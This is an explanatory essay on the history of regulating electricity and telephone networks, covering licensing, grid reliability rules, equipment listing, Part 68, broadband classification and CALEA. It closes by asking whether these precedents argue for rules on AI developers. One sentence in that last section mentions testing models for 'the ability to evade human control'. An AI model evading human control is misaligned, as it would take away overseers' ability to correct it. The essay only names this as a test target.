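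Serious reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to measure well how many licensing has prevented. It has not prevented all of them, since the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was licensed when it partly melted down in 1979. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised both the industry and the regulator for trusting too much in equipment and paying too little attention to the people operating it.

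Compliance with a limit on smoke is much easier to check, because a monitor in the chimney measures the smoke continuously. In 1990 Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit, to reduce acid rain. The government issued a limited number of allowances, each good for one ton, and a plant that cut its emissions further than it had to could sell its spare allowances. Emissions from power stations fell from nearly 16 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010. Cheaper rail transport also helped, by making low-sulphur coal from Wyoming more attractive, as did later regulations that tightened the limits.

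Price regulators sometimes dealt with pollution as well. Gocke describes how New York's Public Service Commission reduced smoke in New York City in the 1940s and 1950s by moving the city from coal-based fuels to natural gas. The commission used its authority over the gas companies' prices and service to help secure supplies, oversee new pipelines and divide the cost between the companies and their customers. Household appliances designed for the old gas would not work properly with the new one, so the utilities had to convert millions of them. The commission could order these conversions because its power over service standards covered how the companies made the change in people's homes.

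### The wires

State commissions also imposed a duty to serve, which required a utility to connect anyone in its territory on reasonable terms. This duty accompanied the exclusive territory that Insull wanted, because a customer the utility refused had no other supplier. The utility could insist on payment and safe wiring, but it ordinarily could not choose customers by what they wanted the power for.

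Rules on wire safety came earlier. In the 1880s New York lit its main streets with arc lamps, which used high voltages and ran on poorly insulated overhead wires. The state legislature ordered the state's largest cities to put all electric, telephone and telegraph wires underground by November 1885. According to the New York Supreme Court's decision in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant* (1889), everyone soon recognised that this was impossible. The legislature then created a commission, and later a Board of Electrical Control, to provide underground conduits and issue permits. By 1889 there were still not enough conduits for the arc-light companies' wires.

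The companies were also reluctant to bury their wires. After the blizzard of March 1888 brought down poles and live wires across New York City, the Brush Electric Company threatened to leave the city if it had to bury its wires, according to a City University of New York history of the period. A coroner's report on an 1889 death, quoted by the NYC Municipal Archives, called the overhead wires "a constant danger to life".

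On 11 October 1889, a telegraph lineman died in the overhead wires in New York, and his burning body hung above a lunchtime crowd. The mayor ordered the high-voltage arc lights off. Three days later, more than a thousand lights went out (Jonnes, 2004, *New York City's First Blackout*). The problem did not involve Thomas Edison's separate system, which carried current at lower voltage through underground cables.

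The arc-light companies obtained an injunction to stop the city cutting down their wires. They argued that the Board of Electrical Control had refused them permission to make repairs. The New York Supreme Court, which despite its name is not the state's highest court, reversed the injunction. Its judges held that anyone running such a dangerous business must use "the highest degree of diligence" and inspect its own equipment. If the board had wrongly withheld a permit, the companies should have gone to court to get it. City officials could remove a dangerous wire without warning, but no more than was necessary.

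Workers then cut down miles of wire. *Electric Lighting*, an article in New Zealand's *Otago Daily Times* in February 1890, reported that New York was preparing to return to gas lighting. It also reported explosions in the new underground conduits, where gas from leaking mains had apparently collected and caught fire. The conduits eventually worked, and the poles came down over the next few years. The original law had failed partly because it gave each company a duty that depended on conduits nobody had yet built.

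Britain's problem was different because it barely had a network. In the 1920s about 600 local companies and municipal suppliers served the country, many from small, inefficient power stations. An act of 1926 created the Central Electricity Board, a public corporation, to build a national grid. The owners kept their power stations, but the board decided when selected stations would run, bought their output and sold it to local suppliers. The main grid was operating by the mid-1930s, so a town could draw on distant stations in an emergency and needed less spare generating capacity of its own. Municipalities and private companies continued to run local supply until nationalisation in 1948.

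On an interconnected grid, one company's mistakes can cut off power to other companies' customers. On 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim, and a software fault had disabled the alarms in its control room. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario had lost power. An industry body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), already had voluntary rules on how to run the grid, and investigators found that companies had broken several of them.

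Congress made reliability standards for the power grid compulsory in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts them with the industry, a federal commission approves them, and violators face fines of up to $1 million a day. The standards apply to owners, operators and users of the high-voltage system, but not to local distribution. The first 83 mandatory standards took effect in 2007. In 2009, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

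Large blackouts are too rare to show how many the standards have prevented. In February 2021, extreme cold shut down power stations in Texas, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. Federal investigators had recommended that plants prepare better for winter after a similar but smaller failure in 2011, but no mandatory standard required it and many plant owners had not done it.

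### Insurers, tests and labels

Early electric wiring often set buildings on fire, and fire insurers paid for the damage. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters published rules for electric lighting in 1881. Insurers could enforce such rules without a law by refusing to cover a building or charging its owner more. By the mid-1890s the United States had five wiring codes, and equipment that satisfied one could fail another. Insurers, engineers and manufacturers replaced them with a single National Electrical Code in 1897.

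A wiring code is of limited use if nobody knows whether the switches and cables are any good. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of the testing company Underwriters Laboratories, traces the company's origins to the Chicago world's fair of 1893. Insurers considered refusing to cover the fair because miles of electrical wiring ran close to flammable jute and plaster. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, whose inspections helped persuade them to insure it. In 1894, with money from insurers and some equipment makers, Merrill opened a small laboratory above a fire-patrol station. The laboratory published its first list of approved fittings in 1898.

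By 1914, when Merrill described the system in an address that Schulte (2012), in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, reprints, the laboratory was also inspecting factories. Taking a light switch as an example, the whole process worked roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer sent a sample to the laboratory, where engineers tested it against a published standard.
2. A council of 22 outside experts reviewed the results. If they approved the switch, the laboratory listed it.
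3. Inspectors visited the factory, tested its output, and allowed labels only on switches that matched the approved sample.
4. An electrician installed a labelled switch in a building, following the National Electrical Code.
5. An inspector from the insurer or the city checked the work. The owner's insurance premium, or the city's permission to use the wiring, depended on the result.

Merrill insisted that testing a sample was not enough, because a manufacturer could pass the test and then make something worse. His inspectors worked at about 1,000 factories, and manufacturers had used about 40 million labels in the previous year, compared with a few thousand when the service began nine years earlier. For some industries, the laboratory also retested products after months or years of use. Merrill thought the labels protected good manufacturers too, because a competitor could no longer win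 customers by quietly lowering quality.

Cities and states gradually wrote the National Electrical Code into their building laws, so rules that had started as conditions of insurance became conditions of a building permit. Federal workplace rules now also require most electrical equipment to be approved by a recognised laboratory. Household appliances face no such general federal requirement, but large retailers usually insist on certification, so manufacturers that want to sell widely have little choice but to get it.

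Private regulation of this sort works best when the insurer pays for the harm. A fire insurer loses money when a building burns, but ordinarily not when someone dies of an electric shock, so it has less reason to demand protection against shocks. The people who write a private code may also have something to sell. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects wires, recruited about 230 people to join the association responsible for the National Electrical Code and vote against allowing plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a competition-law verdict against the leading maker of steel conduit.

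The number of fires the early system prevented is hard to estimate, because electricity was spreading through American buildings at the same time and there was no obvious comparison group. There is better evidence for a later product standard, which covered hair dryers. In the early 1980s about 16 Americans a year died when a plugged-in hair dryer came into contact with water, often in a bath. Underwriters Laboratories' voluntary standard required protection against this from 1987 for dryers that were switched off, and from 1991 whether the dryer was on or off. Deaths fell to an average of less than one a year.

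The hair dryer standard very likely saved lives, because it addressed one specific cause of death and deaths from that cause fell soon after the change. The wiring code may explain some of the decline, since it had already required new bathrooms to have sockets that cut off the current when it leaks. Neither rule required anything of the power company.

Appliance-efficiency standards address wasted energy. California introduced standards for refrigerators in the 1970s, and Congress passed a national law in 1987 that applied to manufacturers from 1990. A typical new American refrigerator used about 1,800 kilowatt-hours a year in the mid-1970s and about 500 after the 2001 federal standard took effect, even though refrigerators had become somewhat larger.

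Because the rules covered every manufacturer, this comparison over time cannot show how much of the fall in consumption would have happened anyway. Higher electricity prices in the 1970s and better insulation and compressors may also have contributed. But average consumption dropped sharply around the dates when new standards took effect, which suggests that the standards caused a large part of the improvement. Households saved electricity without having to compare the running costs of every model.

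### When a court treats electricity as a product

After an accident, a court may have to decide whether electricity is a product or a service. If it is a product, an injured customer can sue the power company under strict liability. In *Ransome v. Wisconsin Electric Power Company* (1979), Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that electricity was a product, in a case about a house fire caused by excessive voltage. A California appeals court reached the same conclusion in *Pierce v. Pacific Gas and Electric* (1985), after a high-voltage surge injured a woman at home.

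Courts that apply strict product liability to electricity generally do so only after it has been delivered, often when it passes through the customer's meter. Someone injured by touching an overhead transmission line must usually prove negligence, because the company has not yet sold that electricity. Other states reject strict liability for electricity altogether. In *Otte v. Dayton Power & Light* (1988), a case about stray voltage on a dairy farm, Ohio's Supreme Court ruled that a utility provides a service rather than a product.

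Even in Wisconsin and California, the power company does not become responsible for everything its electricity does. If it delivers the correct voltage and a badly made toaster starts a fire, the claim is normally against the toaster's manufacturer. If the wiring in the wall was at fault, it is against the electrician or the owner of the building. Regulators divided their duties in much the same way:

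| Level | Hazard or problem | Rule | Main addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Monopoly prices | State price regulation | Utility |
| Production | Hidden charges and excessive debt | Holding-company law of 1935 | Parent company |
| Production | Radiation | Federal licence | Reactor operator |
| Production | Acid rain | Cap on sulphur dioxide | Power station owner |
| Network | Refusal to supply | Duty to serve | Utility |
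| Network | Shocks from overhead wires | New York's burial laws | Owner of the wires |
| Network | Spreading blackouts | Mandatory reliability standards | Grid owners, operators and users |
| Use | Fires and shocks in buildings | Wiring code and product listing | Electricians, building owners and manufacturers |
| Use | Wasted energy | Appliance-efficiency standards | Appliance manufacturers |

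## How telecommunications were regulated: carriers, attached equipment and services

American telephone companies, like power companies, had local monopolies and a duty to serve. Unlike power companies, they also claimed the right to decide what customers plugged into the network. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, courts and federal regulators took that right away and replaced it with a published test of whether a device would harm the network. Regulators also tried to control the transmission of messages while leaving alone the computer services that depended on it. The boundary around equipment lasted, but the one between transmission and computer services kept moving, and the government and the courts argued for more than twenty years about which side broadband internet access belonged on.

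### Common carriage and the Communications Act

A common carrier is a business legally required to serve everyone on non-discriminatory terms. English judges imposed such duties on ferries and inns long before the telephone, and American law developed them for the railways in the nineteenth century (Werbach 2005, *The Federal Computer Commission*). In return for accepting everyone's business, a telephone company is ordinarily not liable for what people say over its lines.

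The Communications Act of 1934 applied this principle to interstate telephone and telegraph service and created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to enforce it. The main instrument was the tariff, a public document that the carrier wrote and filed with the FCC, setting out its prices and conditions. The terms had to be "just and reasonable" and could not discriminate unreasonably between customers. The FCC could reject a tariff or, after a hearing, write the terms itself. If it did neither, the carrier's terms bound everyone who used the service. States kept their authority over local calls.

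AT&T's local companies provided about 80% of American telephone service, according to *Does Bell Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Benefit Consumers*. AT&T also carried almost all long-distance calls and made most of its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric. Its tariffs prohibited customers from attaching any device that the telephone company had not supplied, and the company could cut off anyone who disobeyed. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals (1982), until 1968 a telephone company also had to provide all the equipment its customers needed.

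AT&T defended the prohibition on engineering grounds, arguing that it needed control over every part of the system because it was responsible for making the whole system work. It also said that if other firms supplied some of the equipment, nobody would know whom to blame for a fault, and those firms would resist any improvement to the network that made their products obsolete. The prohibition also protected Western Electric from competition.

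### A rubber cup and a radio link

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use, but AT&T's warnings led some distributors to stop selling it. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948 and waited seven years for a decision. The FCC found that the cup did no physical damage to telephone equipment, but sided with AT&T because the cup could make the speaker sound quieter and slightly distorted to the person on the other end.

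The D.C. Circuit overturned this decision in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States* (1956). AT&T accepted that a customer could get the same privacy by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which distorted the voice at least as much. Either method affected only the two people on the call. The judges held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". They also criticised the procedure under which AT&T could sell its own accessories until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor needed the FCC's permission first.

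In 1957 the FCC told AT&T to allow the Hush-A-Phone and any other harmless device. AT&T filed a revised tariff that still prohibited most attachments, and the FCC let it take effect.

The next challenge came from Thomas Carter, a Texan whose company made about 4,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966. The Carterfone linked a telephone to a two-way radio, so that someone on an oil rig or a ranch could talk to a person on an ordinary line. An operator placed the telephone's handset in a cradle, which passed the sound to the radio without any wires between the two. When AT&T told customers that the device was forbidden, Carter sued under competition law, and the courts sent the tariff question to the FCC.

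An FCC hearing examiner found the Carterfone useful and harmless. He would have allowed it but kept the general prohibition, because he feared other devices might seriously damage the network. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) instead struck the prohibition down. The commissioners objected that it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones, and they found no evidence that the examiner's fear was justified. Telephone companies could still refuse a device that actually caused harm, and they could set reasonable technical standards. If they improved the network, the owners of outdated devices would have to upgrade them or stop using them.

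Before the 1968 decision, an inventor had to persuade the FCC that a device was safe, but afterwards the telephone company needed a reason to exclude it.

### AT&T's protective devices

AT&T stopped prohibiting customers from wiring their own equipment to the network, but required them to use a connecting device that the telephone company supplied and charged for. Only the company could provide dialling equipment, including the ordinary telephone, so customers could add things to the telephone but not replace it.

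In *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the FCC majority allowed these terms to take effect without formally approving them, reasoning that *Carterfone* had dealt with additions to the telephone system, not substitutes for parts of it. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who had written the *Carterfone* opinion six months earlier, dissented. He compared AT&T to a power company demanding a monopoly on toasters, television sets and everything else that plugs into a wall.

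The new tariffs already set numerical limits on the signals customers' equipment could send. A directly wired device, for example, could deliver no more than about 0.06 milliwatts to the telephone exchange, averaged over any three seconds. Even if a manufacturer designed its product to meet the limits, the customer still had to rent AT&T's box. By 1974 there were almost a hundred kinds of these boxes, and by July 1978 about 1.16 million were in use, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*.

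By then it was possible to study whether customers' equipment was harming the network. In 1973 state regulators examined 1,523 reported problems with customer-owned equipment and concluded that the equipment had worsened telephone service. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the same data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. The FCC had the better argument, because AT&T's telephones also broke down, and a list of faults in one group of devices is weak evidence without a comparison.

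Attached equipment could pose a real risk to the telephone network, however. In 1974 Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries. The FCC assumed that four batteries could not harm the network, but the machine had a design fault that could have done so in some circumstances. AT&T agreed to supply protective circuitry, and Phonemate built it into every machine. The episode gave some support to both sides, because it showed that a badly designed product could be dangerous but also that a manufacturer could make it safe without a separate box on the customer's wall.

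### The registration programme

In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme, known as Part 68 after its place in the federal rulebook. It worked as follows:

1. The FCC published technical limits designed to prevent four kinds of harm: electric shocks to telephone workers, damage to the company's equipment, errors in its billing machines, and worse service for people who were not on the call.
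2. A manufacturer showed that a model met the limits and registered it. It did not have to register each individual telephone.
3. The customer connected the registered model through a standard plug and socket.
4. The telephone company had to accept it. Customers could still connect unregistered equipment through a protective device.

Part 68 covered sound quality only where poor quality harmed the network. Otherwise the FCC left sound quality to buyers, as the *Hush-A-Phone* judges had. The telephone companies' own new equipment had to meet the same limits, so AT&T could not hold its competitors to a stricter standard than its own products had to meet.

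The programme resembled the product listing that fire insurers had set up for electrical fittings. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) explains that Part 68's basic obligation was on the telephone companies, which had to connect any equipment that passed, although the rules appeared to regulate manufacturers. Manufacturers complied because few customers would buy a telephone they could not plug in. Werbach adds that the programme moved the power to decide what could connect from AT&T to a government agency. A technical standard for a socket constrains the firms on both sides, so the FCC's rules on what telephone companies had to accept also constrained what manufacturers built.

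State regulators and telephone companies challenged the programme in court. People used their telephones for local calls more than 97% of the time, and local service was a state responsibility. The Fourth Circuit nevertheless upheld Part 68 in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The same telephone made both local and interstate calls, so a state ban on attaching it for local calls would have made the federal right to attach it for interstate calls useless.

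The states also worried about losing a subsidy. They let telephone companies charge businesses more than cost for switchboards and extension telephones, and used the surplus to keep basic home service cheap. Competition in equipment threatened that surplus. One judge dissented because the FCC had not studied the effect on household bills. He cited a state regulators' estimate that open connection would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980, and AT&T's estimate that registration alone would cost it $94 million in the first year. The majority answered that states could replace the subsidy, for example by charging businesses more for their lines. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

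### Prices, entry and harm to the network

By 2000 the FCC credited Part 68 with lower prices, more competition and new kinds of equipment, including computer modems. It gave no figures for the size of these effects, but *The State of Competition in Telecommunications*, by Egan, Waverman and colleagues, provides some. No supplier had more than 26% of the market for private office switchboards in any year from 1984 to 1987, and AT&T had 21% in 1987. So many firms made ordinary telephones that Egan and colleagues could not estimate each one's share. Prices had fallen steeply, largely because of imports from Asia.

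These figures show a competitive market, but not how much Part 68 contributed to it. The FCC also removed customers' equipment from price regulation in the early 1980s, a court broke up AT&T in 1984, and electronics were becoming cheaper everywhere. But before Part 68, a competitor could not connect its telephone without AT&T's permission or a connecting box from AT&T, so some rule of this kind was probably necessary for competition to develop.

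There is less evidence on harm to the network after registration began. When the FCC consulted the industry in 1999, the participants, including telephone companies, agreed that the network still needed protection and that all but a few of the technical limits were necessary. They also agreed that private bodies could take over most of the setting of limits and registering of equipment. Telephone companies would hardly have accepted this transfer if registered equipment had been causing serious trouble.

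The programme's clearest weakness was delay. Changing a federal rule takes a long time, and the FCC had to grant individual waivers for some new technologies, including equipment for fast internet access over telephone lines. It therefore gave an industry council the job of publishing technical limits and, as its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001) records, stopped approving equipment itself. Manufacturers now use a private certifier or declare compliance themselves. Telephone companies still had to connect compliant equipment.

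### The Computer Inquiries

By the mid-1960s businesses were renting time on distant computers over telephone lines. The FCC worried that telephone companies might use their monopoly to favour their own computer services, by giving competitors poor lines or by subsidising computing with telephone revenue. It also worried that treating every computer service that used a telephone line as a common carrier would burden a young and competitive industry with tariffs and price controls. It addressed both concerns in three proceedings, the Computer Inquiries, decided in 1971, 1980 and 1986.

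The FCC's first Computer Inquiry classified services by what the computer was doing. *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) describes a distinction between computers that ran communications networks and computers that people used at the end of a line. The FCC regulated only the first kind of activity. It classified services that combined the two by their main purpose. Large telephone companies other than AT&T could sell data processing only through a separate company. An earlier antitrust settlement kept AT&T out of the business altogether.

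The distinction quickly became hard to apply. According to History of Computer Communications, the rules of the time would have required the government's experimental ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, to operate as a common carrier if anyone had sold it to the public. Cheap microprocessors then put computing power into office terminals. In the mid-1970s, FCC staff rejected an AT&T terminal that could store and edit messages because they considered this data processing, but the commissioners overruled them.

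In the second inquiry the FCC classified the service the customer bought. A basic service moved the customer's information from one place to another over a path that was "virtually transparent". An enhanced service also changed the form or content of the information, gave the customer additional or different information, or let the customer interact with stored information. The FCC kept basic service under common-carrier regulation and did not regulate enhanced service.

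A telephone call was basic under these definitions, while voicemail was enhanced because the caller left a stored message. A telephone company that owned its lines and sold enhanced services also had to sell the underlying transmission to competitors on the same terms it gave itself. AT&T had to put its enhanced services in a separate subsidiary. The rules depended on the type of service, but the duties that protected enhanced services fell on the carriers that supplied the transmission.

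Some ordinary telephone features still did not fit the division between basic and enhanced services. Speed dialling met the definition of an enhanced service because the network had to store the customer's numbers, yet people still considered it part of telephone service. The FCC created a category of "adjunct" services, which it treated as basic because they only helped people make calls. Translation between computer formats was harder to classify. A customer sending data between two incompatible machines only wanted it delivered, but the network had to change its form on the way. Cannon discusses the two kinds of service separately in the history of the second inquiry.

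In its third inquiry, the FCC kept the distinction between basic and enhanced services but changed the safeguards. Separate subsidiaries were expensive and prevented telephone companies from combining services in useful ways, so the FCC let the companies offer both kinds of service without them if they kept separate accounts and gave competitors equally good connections. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out this decision in 1990 and part of its replacement in 1994 because the FCC had not adequately explained why the weaker safeguards would be enough.

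Despite these problems, the inquiries let internet providers in the 1990s buy ordinary telephone lines and start a business without asking the telephone company's permission. Cannon concludes that the inquiries contributed to the internet's success. Werbach similarly argues that the early internet did not need direct regulation because the FCC already regulated the lines it ran on.

### The break-up of AT&T and the 1996 Act

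The Justice Department sued AT&T for monopolisation in 1974. Under a settlement that took effect on 1 January 1984, AT&T kept long-distance service and manufacturing but gave up its local companies, which became seven independent regional firms. The settlement barred these firms from making equipment or selling long-distance service between regions, so they had little reason to favour one supplier or long-distance company over another.

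AT&T's share of the interstate market fell from 91% in 1984 to 78% in 1988. Over those years, interstate call prices fell by about 30% and local service prices rose by about 48%, well above general inflation, based on compounding the yearly changes listed by Egan and colleagues. The dissenting judge of 1977 was right that household bills were vulnerable, but local prices rose mainly because long-distance calls stopped subsidizing local service, rather than because of competition in equipment.

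The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to bring competition to local service too. Existing local companies had to connect with new competitors and lease them parts of their networks. The regional companies could offer long-distance service once they had opened their own markets. Speta (2004), in *Deregulating Telecommunications in Internet Time*, judged that the Act had produced more litigation and less local competition than its supporters expected.

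The Act also wrote a version of the FCC's old distinction into law. A "telecommunications service" offers to transmit information of the customer's choosing for the public, without changing its form or content, and is subject to common-carrier duties. An "information service" lets customers obtain, store or process information by means of telecommunications, and is not subject to those duties. Congress did not specify which category broadband connections belonged to.

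### Whether broadband is transmission

Most broadband companies sell a line to the home together with services that make it usable. These include the domain name system, which converts a web address into the numerical address of a machine, and caching, which keeps copies of popular pages nearby so that they load faster. Broadband resembles telephone service if these are incidental to the line, but looks more like an information service if the line and the services are a single product.

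| Year | Body | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | FCC | Cable broadband is an information service |
| 2005 | Supreme Court | Upholds the FCC's decision |
| 2015 | FCC | Broadband is a telecommunications service |
| 2016 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the FCC's decision |
| 2017 | FCC | Broadband is an information service |
| 2019 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the classification |
| 2024 | FCC | Broadband is a telecommunications service |
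| 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Broadband is an information service |

In 2005, six Supreme Court justices found the 1996 definitions ambiguous and deferred to the FCC. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, compared cable companies to a pizzeria that claims not to offer delivery because it delivers only its own pizzas. That deference later allowed the FCC to reverse its position each time its majority changed, since the courts could accept opposite answers as reasonable.

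The practical issue was network neutrality, the principle that a broadband company should not block or slow lawful traffic or charge websites for faster delivery. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down rules against blocking and discrimination because they amounted to common-carrier duties, which the FCC could not impose on an information service. Supporters of such federal rules therefore first had to win the argument over how broadband was classified.

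The two sides also disagreed about market power. The Free State Foundation (2009), an advocacy group, argued that broadband companies faced competition and no longer had the dominance that had justified the Computer Inquiries. The Consumer Federation of America's *Pragmatic, Progressive* (2020) pointed to a long history of abuse by dominant networks and predicted that the FCC would eventually reverse its 2017 decision. The number of broadband companies in a town matters a great deal in deciding whether to regulate them, but it has no bearing on whether broadband changes the form of a customer's information. Because Congress had tied common-carrier duties to a technical description of the service, lawyers spent two decades arguing about domain names and caching, even though competition was the more important question.

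In June 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, reading the Act for itself, set aside the FCC's 2024 order. It held that broadband companies offer an information service because, at a minimum, they give customers the capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere. In August 2025 the main advocacy groups that had defended the order said they would not appeal to the Supreme Court. Unless Congress changes the law, a future FCC will find it much harder to change the classification again. States have some room to act, and California has enforced its own net neutrality law since 2021.

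### Regulating by layers

Some scholars proposed replacing these categories with ones based on the internet's design. Engineers build the internet in layers, each of which uses the one below regardless of how that one works internally. In 2002 Werbach suggested that regulators distinguish the physical network, the logical layer that addresses and routes data, the applications, and the content. They would assess market power and open access separately at each layer, instead of deciding whether a whole company or service was "telephone" or "cable".

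In 2004 the legal scholars Lawrence Solum and Minn Chung turned this idea into a principle for lawmakers. A law should avoid making one layer treat data differently according to what happens at another. If a law must do this, it should act as close as possible to the layer where the problem arises. Otherwise it will usually affect much more than its target, because the lower layers carry all the traffic.

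A Pennsylvania law of 2002 required internet providers to block child sexual abuse material on websites that the state attorney general identified. Providers mostly did this by blocking numerical addresses, but thousands of websites can share one address. A federal court found in 2004 that attempts to block fewer than 400 websites had also cut off more than a million unrelated ones, and it struck the law down. Where the authorities could reach the people who ran or hosted the sites, acting against them would have been far more precise.

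A problem can also start in a lower layer and harm the layers above it. In 2005 a small telephone company blocked the software ports that Vonage, an internet calling service, needed to reach its customers. The FCC made the company stop the blocking and pay $15,000. The layers principle supports this remedy because it was directed at the network, where the blocking took place.

Critics doubt that regulators should enforce separation between layers. The legal scholar Christopher Yoo argues that some restrictions by network owners are efficient and that owners usually have good reason to let useful applications run. Werbach replies that, if so, AT&T should have welcomed other firms' telephones, yet it fought them for decades. This is a strong historical point, but AT&T's prices were regulated. Because it could not charge more for its lines, it had a special incentive to make its profit on equipment.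 A broadband company that sets its own prices has less need to do this.

Dividing telecommunications into layers is also a simplification. One firm can operate at several layers, and a spam filter has to inspect content to manage traffic. Sometimes a government cannot easily reach the layer where a harm arises, so it may give a carrier the duty to address it because the carrier is identifiable and nearby.

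### A duty on carriers because of what users do

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) imposes a duty of this kind. Police could once tap a telephone by attaching wires to the suspect's line. Digital switches, call forwarding and mobile telephones made this harder, and the FBI warned that it would lose the ability to carry out court-approved wiretaps.

CALEA requires telecommunications carriers to design their networks so that they can isolate a particular customer's calls and deliver them, with the numbers dialled, to an authorised agency. The police still need a court order or other legal authority for each interception. The government may not dictate the design of equipment, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard is treated as complying. A carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the means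 to undo it. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment.

Users' crimes are the justification for CALEA, but its duty applies to every carrier in advance, whether or not any of the carrier's customers is a suspect. This is hard to reconcile with the layers principle but easier to defend on practical grounds, since a suspect will not cooperate with a wiretap and only the carrier can make one possible on its network.

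CALEA exempts information services, so the dispute over classification affected it too. In 2005 the FCC extended the Act to broadband companies and to internet calling services that connect with the telephone network, even though it had just persuaded the Supreme Court that cable broadband was an information service. The FCC relied on a clause in CALEA that covers services replacing a substantial part of local telephone service. The D.C. Circuit upheld the extension in 2006 by two votes to one, so a cable broadband connection counted as telecommunications under wiretap law while remaining an information service under common carriage law.

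Security experts had long warned that a system built for police wiretaps could let others listen too. In November 2024 American authorities disclosed that hackers working for China had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered police requests. The FCC ruled in January 2025 that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling in November 2025, after a change of majority, saying it had misread the Act.

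## How far the electricity and telephone precedents apply to AI

Governments regulated the producers and networks of electricity and telephone service, as well as their uses. This history contradicts a common argument against rules on AI developers, that governments have traditionally regulated the uses of a technology and left its producers alone. But it is weak support for regulating AI developers, because many of the rules dealt with local monopolies. AI has hazards that electricity did not, and some arise before anyone outside the developer uses the model.

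### The argument from history

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments regulated the applications of earlier general-purpose technologies and left the underlying technology alone.
2. That approach worked.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that matter.
4. Governments should therefore regulate applications of AI, and not the development of models.

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, Perault (2025) bases his case on the history of the internet. Lawmakers placed no duties on TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data, or on HTTP and SMTP, the equivalent rules for web pages and email. Developers could build whatever they liked with these protocols, but the law held them responsible if they did something illegal. Perault adds that the law punishes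 people who attack someone with a hammer but doesn't set rules for making hammers. He wants prosecutors to have the money and technical training to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection when people use AI to break them.

a16z has since accepted some rules on developers. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would require developers of the more powerful base models to disclose basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses. It would also direct a federal office to test for dangerous capabilities, including help with biological attacks and the ability to evade human control. In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a 2026 a16z podcast episode, the speakers want lawmakers to concentrate on harmful uses until they better understand the risks that AI adds to existing ones. This is an argument for waiting, and new evidence about those risks could defeat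 it regardless of how governments treated earlier technologies.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng prefers the example of electric motors. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he told a US Senate forum that regulators can assess a blender or an electric car but not a motor that might go into either. He compared regulating large AI models to regulating high-horsepower motors, and pointed out that a small motor can also drive a dangerous medical device. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng argues that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would close or make motors too small to be useful. Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, similarly notes that a car manufacturer is not liable when a suicide bomber drives one of its cars into a market.

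### Earlier rules on producers and networks

Governments regulated the supply of electricity and telephone service as well as their applications. American regulators set power companies' prices, licensed reactors and made rules for the grid, and the FCC controlled telephone carriers' terms decades before it registered telephones. CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that regulators of steam and electricity waited until the dangers of specific applications became visible. Regulators did often wait for visible dangers, but New York's early laws dealt with overhead wires, which were part of the network rather than an application.

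Ng's example has a similar problem, because the United States does regulate electric motors. Since 1997, many industrial motors have had to meet federal efficiency standards that vary with horsepower. These standards limit wasted energy, which an engineer can measure on the motor itself. They do not contradict Ng's point that a motor's power is a poor guide to the danger of the machine it drives.

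Lawmakers left TCP/IP alone, as Perault says, but the early internet ran over telephone lines, which the FCC did regulate. A protocol is also a poor match for an AI model. It is a published specification that anyone may follow, so it is more like a published training method than like a trained model, which a company has paid to produce and which can carry out tasks.

Governments have sometimes regulated computers and software directly. The FCC has limited the radio interference from computers since around 1980, which affects how manufacturers build them. For most of the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so browser makers shipped weaker versions abroad. The a16z speakers draw on the encryption debates, and that episode supports their doubts about controlling software at its source, but it does not fit Perault's account of what governments have traditionally done.

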